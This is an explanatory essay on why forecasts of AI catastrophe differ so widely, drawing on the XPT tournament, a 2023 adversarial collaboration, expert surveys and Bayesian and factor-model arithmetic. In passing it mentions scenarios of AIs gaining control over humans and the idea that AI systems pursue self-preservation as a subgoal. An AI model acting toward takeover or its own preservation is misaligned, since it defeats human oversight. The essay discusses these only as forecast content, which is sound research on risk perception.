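# Do general attitudes toward technology predict AI risk forecasts better than evidence?

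## What the question asks and what would answer it

A forecast of AI risk is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing a particular disaster by a particular date, informally called p(doom). Informed people disagree widely about it. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected some public estimates: 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist; 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

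These people have access to much the same research. They may have read different parts of it, or some of them may have read it badly. Or their numbers may come largely from dispositions, which are stable tendencies that shape a person's answers to many questions, whatever the evidence on each. An obvious candidate is the person's attitude toward technology, meaning a disposition to see technology in general as good or bad, safe or dangerous. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling, which gives this explanation some support.

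### Asking everyone the same thing

Some of the spread comes from wording. Scribner points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Deadlines vary too. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford also cites a panel of AI forecasting programs that put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Much of that contrast could come from the dates. But wording can't explain why the panel's figure for 2050, below 5%, is still less than half of Hubinger's, since it covers a milder disaster and allows more time.

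Forecasts are easier to compare when everyone answers the same question. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people, half of them skeptical about AI risk and half concerned, to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that left world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' initial answers ran from 0.0000001% (one in a billion) to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%. The researchers had picked people who disagreed, so these ranges do not describe experts at large, but they do show that people can disagree enormously even when the question is carefully worded.

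Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Studies of this kind compare them with domain experts, whom the organizers recruit for their knowledge of the subject. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the experts gave much higher probabilities of AI-caused extinction than the superforecasters, and months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts.

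Forecasters earn the name "superforecaster" by scoring well on past questions. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One question reveals little, but averages over hundreds of questions separate good forecasters from bad ones. This method doesn't work for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and that nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction occurred. Neither group therefore has a track record on extinction, and their disagreement has to be studied in some other way.

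### How shared evidence can leave people apart

It is tempting to think that two reasonable people who see the same evidence must end up close together, and that if they don't, one of them has ignored it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why this is wrong. The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then:

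posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In a hypothetical case, Ann starts out thinking the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. Both then learn of an event that they agree is five times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't.

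| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 | |
| Posterior odds (prior odds × 5) | 5 to 99 | 5 to 4 | |
| Posterior probability | 4.8% | 55.6% | 51 points |
| Log-odds before | −4.60 | −1.39 | 3.21 |
| Log-odds after | −2.99 | 0.22 | 3.21 |

Both have followed the rule, and they are now much further apart in percentage points. The last two rows use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so on this scale the same evidence moves everyone by the same distance, here 1.61, and the gap between Ann and Ben stays the same. Reassuring evidence works the same way in reverse. With a likelihood ratio of one fifth, Ann would fall to 0.2% and Ben to 4.8%. The gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to under 5, which looks like convergence, but the gap in log-odds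 would not change. Ann would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach Ben's starting probability.

So disagreement after shared evidence does not by itself show whether someone ignored the evidence or everyone read it fairly. The example assumes that Ann and Ben agree on the figure of 5, but real people often disagree about what an event means. It also leaves out what Ann and Ben might learn from each other. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors must hold identical posteriors if their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the result and the doubts about applying it, chiefly that real people rarely share a prior.

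Members of the same research team have offered two accounts of the real forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that their two groups began with different priors and then got little new evidence from reading each other's comments, which is close to the case of Ann and Ben. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, are less charitable about the XPT. They write that the failure to converge "would be puzzling" if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions that would resolve too far in the future for wrong answers to embarrass them. They note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Unlike disagreement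 alone, these patterns are some evidence of bias.

### Three dispositions under one name

If priors differ this much, something must cause the difference. "General attitudes toward technology" is a loose name for that cause, and it can refer to at least three dispositions that need not go together.

"General attitudes toward technology" most naturally means how much a person likes or distrusts technology, that is, whether they expect new machines to do good or harm on the whole.

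A person can expect fast or slow change without liking or disliking technology. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable from the outset. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Trusting or doubting long theoretical arguments concerns what counts as a good reason. The concerned group gave weight to arguments with several steps of logic, and the skeptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. One skeptic said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". A small difference in trust can matter a lot here, because the steps multiply. Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs six things to be true. A reader who gives each step 80%, given the ones before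 it, ends at 26%, and a reader who gives each step 50% ends at 1.6%. (The direction depends on the framing. A concerned participant remarked that people in that camp do the same multiplication on survival, for which they think a whole series of things must go right.)

Rosenberg and colleagues based these observations on what participants wrote and said. They did not measure either disposition separately, and they hardly mention liking for technology.

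It matters to keep the three dispositions separate because they can push a forecast in opposite directions. Someone may love technology but think the danger is high because they expect it to remake the world within ten years. Amodei and Hubinger both work at a company that builds advanced AI, and both give odds of catastrophe that most people would find alarming. A job is a poor measure of temperament, so this proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that every high forecast comes from a dislike of technology. A study that combined all three dispositions into one score of "optimism about technology" could find no relation to forecasts even if each disposition affected them.

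### Three claims and the data each needs

The suspicion that dispositions lie behind the forecasts can mean any of three things, each stronger than the last:

1. People's answers to different questions correlate.
2. A measured attitude predicts people's forecasts.
3. The attitude predicts their forecasts better than exposure to evidence does.

The claim about correlation can be tested by asking the same people several questions, but how much the result means depends on which questions are asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one picturing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the first belief is a reason for the second,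 so people who reason consistently would produce that correlation even without a general disposition. Correlations between beliefs about unrelated subjects are stronger evidence of such a disposition. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that beliefs about different risks were correlated in the XPT, and suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. That correlation still doesn't establish what the shared tendency is.

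To show that an attitude predicts forecasts, researchers have to measure the attitude with questions that don't also measure the forecast. Field asked survey respondents when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science and mathematics. The answers tracked beliefs about risk, but they may simply be the forecast in another form, since a person who thinks such a system might kill everyone will want to delay it. It would be better to ask about other technologies, and to ask before the forecasting starts. The analysis should use the log-odds of the forecasts. In percentage points, the difference between 0.001% and 1% looks tiny next to the difference between 20% and 40%, even though moving from 0.001% to 1% takes far more evidence.

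Comparing general attitudes with evidence as predictors requires measuring both in the same people, and exposure to evidence is harder to measure. Field asked participants how well they knew four concepts from AI safety research. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. The participants least familiar with the four concepts were also the least concerned. But all four come from the work of researchers who take the risk seriously, so the list measures exposure to one side's arguments. On a second list, of standard machine-learning concepts, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than the rest, so which group looks better informed depends on the list used.

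Even a fair list could give the wrong result, because ten questions about attitudes will usually measure a person more reliably than one vague question about reading, and the better-measured quantity tends to predict better for that reason alone. No questionnaire can fix a second problem, which is that comparing attitude with exposure shows what explains the differences between people, but not how far evidence has shifted the whole group. Ann and Ben saw exactly the same evidence, so exposure to it cannot predict any of the difference between them, and their priors predict all of it. The strongest of the three claims is therefore true of them, even though the evidence moved them both by exactly the right amount.

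### Predicting, causing and discrediting

An attitude can predict a forecast without causing it. A person who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may turn against technology in general, so that the forecast produces the attitude, or a profession or circle of friends may shape both. The same is true of exposure to safety concepts. Field writes that unfamiliarity with them "appears to significantly influence risk assessment", but the data are correlational, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know these concepts because they work on them.

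In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Because the passages were assigned at random, a difference between the groups' shifts in ratings would come from the reading.

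A before-and-after comparison is weaker but still gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. The median probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This raises the odds from 1 to about 2.3, as would evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. They may have already taken the arguments into account, or they may have been more set in their views, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

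Researchers can assign people different things to read, but they can only observe a temperament such as lifelong distrust of technology. The causal evidence will therefore tend to be better for exposure than for disposition, regardless of which matters more.

Even if someone showed that a disposition causes forecasts, the forecasts could still be right, because whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on AI and what people do with it, not on the forecaster's temperament. To discredit a forecast by its origin, a critic has to show that the disposition makes forecasts less accurate, for example that people who distrust technology have consistently overestimated harm on questions that have since resolved. A disposition that came from long experience of how technologies turn out might even make forecasts better, which is why it matters whether a prior can itself count as evidence. The same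 test applies to low forecasts, since a forecast of one in a billion based on a feeling that nothing ever changes much is as much a product of disposition as a forecast of 65% based on dread.

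## The gap between experts and superforecasters, and why argument did not close it

### The tournament

The XPT gave experts and superforecasters four months, and some money, to change one another's minds. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its four stages:

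1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and could revise again.
4. The merged groups read one another's forecasts and discussions, and members could revise one last time.

Participants typically put in dozens of hours. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030, but nobody can collect such a prize for a forecast about 2100. For the distant questions, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what others will forecast and earn more the closer they come. They also paid bonuses to people who predicted others well and wrote persuasive rationales. Participants could therefore earn money by persuading others and knowing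 what they thought, but could leave their own forecasts for 2100 unchanged without losing money.

These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.7 |
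| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |

The experts are AI specialists in the AI row, 14 biosecurity specialists in the pathogen row, and experts from every field in the row for all causes combined. Accounts of the XPT can seem to contradict each other because they quote different rows, giving "the experts' extinction forecast" as 3% (for AI) or 6% (for all causes). Two other figures for AI extinction, 0.225% and 2%, cover only the participants who answered a survey afterwards.

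The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every risk, and the difference was largest for AI. Still, the gap between the medians is not enormous. A typical superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the typical AI expert's forecast of extinction. Three independent findings would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world where AI wipes out humanity as in one where it doesn't.

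The debate hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues, in the journal paper on the tournament, also found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### Eight weeks with 22 people

Some readers blamed the tournament for the persistent gap. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

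Rosenberg and colleagues recruited all 11 of their skeptics from the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% and defended the figure well. For the 11 concerned participants, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

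The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

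| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Ratio between the groups' odds | 333 | 208 | −0.47 |

The concerned group's final odds are 1 to 4 and the skeptics' are about 1 to 832, a ratio of 208. This is far larger than the XPT's ratio of 8 because the researchers chose people from the two ends of the range. Eight weeks of work closed 8% of the gap on the log-odds scale, and even that figure depends on using medians. The skeptics' average forecast fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, while the concerned group's fell from 28.4% to under 24%, so by the averages both groups became less worried.

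The participants' explanations for their changes are more informative than the medians. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three credited government and public responses to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. A fourth moved from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the arrival of modern humans had been less deadly for other human species than they had assumed. A fifth, the most worried person in the study, went from 65% to 55% because they thought an AI that took over might not kill everyone, at least not at once. This brought their forecast closer to the skeptics' without making the future look much safer. The sixth gave no reason.

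Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, mainly out of concern about a period in which AIs are gaining control over humans but are not yet clearly superior to them. Another doubled their forecast to 0.2%, partly because they realized that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, and partly because people who had built the technology, such as Hinton, were worried. A third raised their forecast after a discussion of instrumental convergence but finished at 2%, below their initial 3%, because they came to expect regulation and secrecy to slow AI down.

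One skeptic started at one in 100 million. On a call, this person estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that this was inconsistent with their current forecast. A Bayesian's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now. The skeptic multiplied the figure by ten, and later by ten again, the second time with "very little in the way of logic". Excluding the typing error, the total change was the largest in the study in log-odds, though it was only about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

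Going by these explanations, the other side's arguments caused only a few of the changes. News from outside the project and a closer reading of the question each caused more.

### What Aumann's theorem demands

Persistent disagreement among people who have argued for weeks looks like a sign that something has gone wrong, and Aumann's theorem seems to turn that impression into a proof:

1. Rational people who share a prior, and whose opinions are common knowledge among them, must agree.
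2. These forecasters learned one another's opinions and the arguments behind them.
3. They still disagreed.
4. So their priors differed, or some of them did not update rationally.

"Common knowledge" is a strong condition. Everyone has to know everyone's opinion, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone's rationality must also be common knowledge.

An example shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose the forecasters Ann and Ben had both started from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann privately finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. Ben finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third and moves to 1 to 27, or 3.6%. They tell each other only these two percentages. Ben knows that Ann started from 10%, so he can infer that her evidence tripled her odds. He triples his own, reaching 3 to 27, or 10%. Ann likewise divides her odds by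 three and also reaches 10%, although neither has shown the other any evidence or made any argument.

If Ben instead thinks that Ann's estimate has always been 25%, or that she tends to overreact to alarming stories, he learns nothing from her figure and stays at 3.6%.

The real forecasters mostly behaved like Ben in this second case. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would conclude if, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had halved their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would find this news uninformative, while the concerned group ranked it among the most informative. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become worried, which the concerned group found much less informative. Each group would learn from its own people changing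 their minds, but little or nothing from the other side doing so.

One skeptic moved toward the group's view, roughly as the theorem implies people should. After lowering their forecast from 0.1% to 0.01%, they noticed that most people's forecasts were higher and doubled their own, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

The argument's conclusion therefore leaves out the possibility that people can share a prior, update rationally and still disagree because they do not regard each other as rational on the subject. Neither side's record gives the other much reason to defer to it, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the XPT's short-run questions. But because their accuracy was so similar, each should give some weight to the other's opinion, unless it has a specific reason to think that the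 other goes wrong about the distant future. Both groups believe they have such a reason. The concerned group thinks that superforecasters lean too heavily on past rates of change, and the skeptics think that safety researchers trust untested theory.

### Did the two sides hear each other out?

The second premise is that the forecasters took in one another's opinions and arguments, which is doubtful for the XPT. Damien Laird, who took part, saw comments and chat messages dwindle as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, had spent a lot of time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, and so was surprised to be arguing with intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. McCluskey admitted to being unprepared to explain why they were wrong.

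Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described similar experiences. One recalled working in a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread.

If limited debate were the main cause, the most active participants should have changed their minds more than the rest, but the institute found that they rarely did so either. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the most active participants may also have been the most committed to their views.

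The 2023 study is a better test. When it ended, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups knew that the skeptics relied on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the shortage of real examples, and that the concerned group relied on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. The clearest mismatch was that skeptics often thought the concerned group would argue that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The concerned group seldom used that argument, perhaps because its members did not think the outcome was unlikely.

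Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an opponent's arguments correctly without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. The researchers allow that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The study also tested the skeptics more thoroughly, since they spent far more hours on it and had a reading list of the concerned group's work. If the concerned group had failed to understand a skeptical argument, the study was less likely to correct that.

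The way the researchers selected skeptics also biases the study toward finding that argument doesn't change minds. Every skeptic had already been through the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded that the risk was substantial was ineligible.

Newcomers responded more to argument. One session at the Harvard event raised the audience's median odds by a factor of about 2.3, while the skeptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 in eight weeks. Within the Harvard audience, too, newcomers moved more. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard survey asked about risk if AI development went unimpeded, and its audience had chosen to attend. But they fit a simple explanation, that an argument changes a person's view most the first time they hear it.

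This limits what the two forecasting studies can show about everyone else. Field found that many AI experts did not know basic concepts from safety research, so experts at large clearly have not all seen the same arguments. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they all read the same material, even though 22 people who had done so still disagreed almost as much as before.

### Who took part, and who left

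The experts in the XPT were specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament about existential risk, not specialists in general. The organizers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online meeting place of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its leading causes. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk.

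About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the experts' median partly reflects how they were recruited. If the organizers had found the same number of AI specialists through academic conferences, the gap with the superforecasters might have been smaller or conceivably absent. Attending a meetup does not make a person's forecast wrong, and someone who takes a danger seriously has good reason to seek out others who do. But the experts' opinions were less independent than one might assume from their number, because people who read the same authors and talk to the same friends tend to repeat the same mistakes. The superforecasters have a version of this problem too, because they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

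According to a reader of the full report who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The reader's explanation was that superforecasters already think of themselves as people who spend their evenings on forecasting tournaments, while most experts find this a strange thing to do. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that openness may also have made them receptive to arguments about extinction.

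Nobody has tested this on the XPT's participants. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that some early reviewers of their own study suspected that the concerned group was more open to experience. The researchers noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and answered more email, which may be a sign of conscientiousness. These are impressions of 22 people whom the researchers had picked for other reasons.

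Recruitment and dropout can explain the groups' initial forecasts more easily than why argument didn't change them. Dropout could explain the lack of change only if the people who left were the ones argument could have persuaded. That is possible, since someone losing confidence in their position has less reason to keep defending it, but we cannot confirm it from the dropout rates alone.

Team loyalty is a more direct explanation for the lack of movement. In the second stage of the XPT, experts and superforecasters worked only with their own group. By the time they met the other group, they had explained their positions to friendly colleagues and had those positions to defend. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides, and thought that attrition had contributed but that other causes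 were stronger. The 2023 study did not remove this pressure, because it sorted people into skeptical and concerned camps from the beginning. If loyalty keeps people from changing their forecasts, it would have done so in both studies. An experiment could test this by mixing the groups from the first day and not telling anyone who belonged to which.

The two camps do not divide neatly into AI experts and skilled forecasters. Several of the concerned participants in 2023 had strong public records of accuracy on short-run questions, and two of the skeptics were domain experts.

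### Looking for confirmation

No one disputes the third premise, that the forecasters still disagreed, but we still have to choose between the possible causes of that disagreement. One possibility is that they looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, as Karger and colleagues suspected forecasters did in the XPT.

A habit like this can lead people to very different forecasts even if they start with the same one and follow Bayes' rule at every step. If there are ten articles about AI, five alarming ones with a likelihood ratio of 2 each and five reassuring ones with a likelihood ratio of one half each, a person who reads all ten ends up where they began. A person who reads four alarming articles and one reassuring one multiplies their odds by 8, while a person who reads four reassuring articles and one alarming one divides theirs by 8, so their odds now differ by a factor of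 64. Both weighed each article they read correctly, but wrongly treated the articles they chose as a fair sample of all ten.

Both observations that the journal paper offers in support concern people who were strongly worried about AI. Their forecasts were extreme only for the distant future, which fits both the theory that people give more biased forecasts when nobody can check them and what worried people say they believe. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future. Someone who honestly held that view should forecast little risk for 2024 and much more for 2100, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias.

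The strong proponents' tendency to overestimate how worried other people were is harder to explain away. A person whose friends all worry about AI will naturally guess that worry is common, as McCluskey's surprise at meeting skeptics illustrates, so the mistake need not come from wishful thinking. But participants could read other groups' forecasts in the last stage of the XPT, and those who had made this mistake should have discovered that other people were less worried than they thought. Anyone who gives other people's judgment some weight then had a reason to lower their own forecast, yet few people changed their minds.

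Tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. If people who predict others' views well also tend to predict events well, this is some reason to put more trust in the skeptics' lower forecasts. However, superforecasters outperformed experts at predicting views because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views, so the result may show only that superforecasters know their own community well.

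Skeptics can read selectively too. A person who collects examples of overhyped inventions will find plenty, and will rarely see events contradict a forecast that nothing terrible happens before 2100. Neither study tracked what participants chose to read outside the assigned material, so we cannot tell how much of the gap selective reading produced. But participants in the 2023 study certainly had different starting points, because the researchers recruited for them.

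### The gap in a newer panel

The XPT's forecasts date from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. LEAP provides a more recent comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

The XPT's superforecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, which is 30 times lower. The difference looks much smaller over a longer period. If the risk XPT participants forecast by 2100 were spread evenly across the years, the superforecasters' 2.13% would come to about 0.8% by 2050, and the AI experts' 12% to about 4.5%. LEAP's 2% lies between the two. This assumption is crude, since the superforecasters' 2030 figure shows they expected the risk to grow. Still, LEAP's experts seem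 noticeably less worried than the XPT's.

LEAP and the XPT recruited different kinds of experts, so their results do not show that experts have become less worried since 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a search for the specialists policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. The XPT's experts had instead volunteered for a tournament about existential risk. This difference in recruitment could lower the median even if no individual had changed their mind. Four years of rapid progress in AI may also have pushed forecasts up or down, and comparing the two medians cannot separate these effects.

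The questions differ as well. The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and LEAP does not use the same definition. The 2023 study shows how much this can matter, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same 22 people about several kinds of disaster:

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
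| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of the same six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The six outcomes are extinction through human misuse of AI, through an AI's intention or through accident; the loss of half the population; and a future in which most people's lives go very badly, either because humans misuse AI or because AI does unintended harm. The groups remain far apart even when the death of most of humanity replaces extinction and very long-lasting collapse, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. The ratio falls to 6.5 when the list includes futures that people survive but in which most lives go very badly. The gap nearly disappears when the deadline is a thousand years away, because the concerned group expects most of the danger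 before 2100, while the skeptics expect it to be spread over the centuries that follow.

The format of a question can affect the answers more than its content does. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

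## When answers to different questions rise and fall together

A general disposition that shapes people's AI forecasts should also affect their answers about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and it describes the forecasts as "highly correlated across topics". This is hard to explain if AI forecasts depend only on what people know about AI, since knowing how neural networks learn shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons.

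The institute's announcement gives no coefficients, so "highly" could cover a wide range. Even a high coefficient can result from a few extreme answers. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, ten participants put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and seven did so for AI. Most of them were superforecasters. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an analyst who works in log-odds has to drop these people or replace their zeros with a tiny number.

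Suppose 95 people give unrelated answers to two questions, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Five more people give answers ten orders of magnitude below the average of the rest on both questions. The correlation among all 100 is 0.83, entirely because of those five. Measuring forecasts in percentage points instead lets a few people with very high forecasts dominate the result. Comparing people's ranks rather than their probabilities largely avoids both problems.

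### A single hidden number for each person

The simplest model of a general disposition assumes that each person has one unobserved quantity, called a common factor, that affects all of their answers:

answer = question average + loading × factor score + remainder

The answer is a forecast in log-odds. The question average is the average answer to that question across people. The factor score is the person's position on the hidden quantity, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. The loading is how strongly answers to the question depend on that quantity, and it can differ between questions. The remainder is the part of the person's answer that the other terms don't explain, and the model assumes that a person's remainders on different questions are unrelated.

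The arithmetic is easiest if we standardize the answers, measuring each one in standard deviations from its question's average. Suppose the AI question and the nuclear question both have loadings of 0.7. People whose factor score is one standard deviation above average will then answer, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above each question's average. Because the factor is the only thing connecting the two answers, their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The factor accounts for a share of the variance in each answer equal to the square of its loading, which is also 0.49, or 49%. The correlation and the share of variance match only because the loadings are equal. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation would be 0.45, and the factor would account for 81% of the variance in one answer and 25% in the other.

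A correlation of 0.49 is weaker than it may sound. If the answers follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the people in the top half on AI will also be in the top half on nuclear war, compared with half if the answers were unrelated. The other 51% of the variance is unrelated to the common factor. These percentages describe differences between people, not how uncertain each person is.

A one-factor model can fit the data without being true. Two questions give one correlation, which many pairs of loadings could produce. Three questions give three correlations and require three loadings, so the model can usually fit them exactly, whatever the real cause. The three correlations among answers about AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons therefore could not show that a single factor lies behind them. Four questions give six correlations but require only four loadings, so the model can fail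 to fit. If the questions are A, B, C and D, the model requires that r(AB) × r(CD) = r(AC) × r(BD) = r(AD) × r(BC), where r is the correlation between two answers. If those products differ by more than chance allows, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

### From a correlation to a worldview

A worldview is a set of broad assumptions about how the world works. The argument that one lies behind the XPT correlations goes roughly like this:

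1. People who give high risks for AI also give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons.
2. These are separate dangers, so a belief about one is no reason for a belief about another.
3. Therefore people must differ in something general that affects all of their answers.
4. That general difference is a worldview, such as the belief that civilization is fragile.

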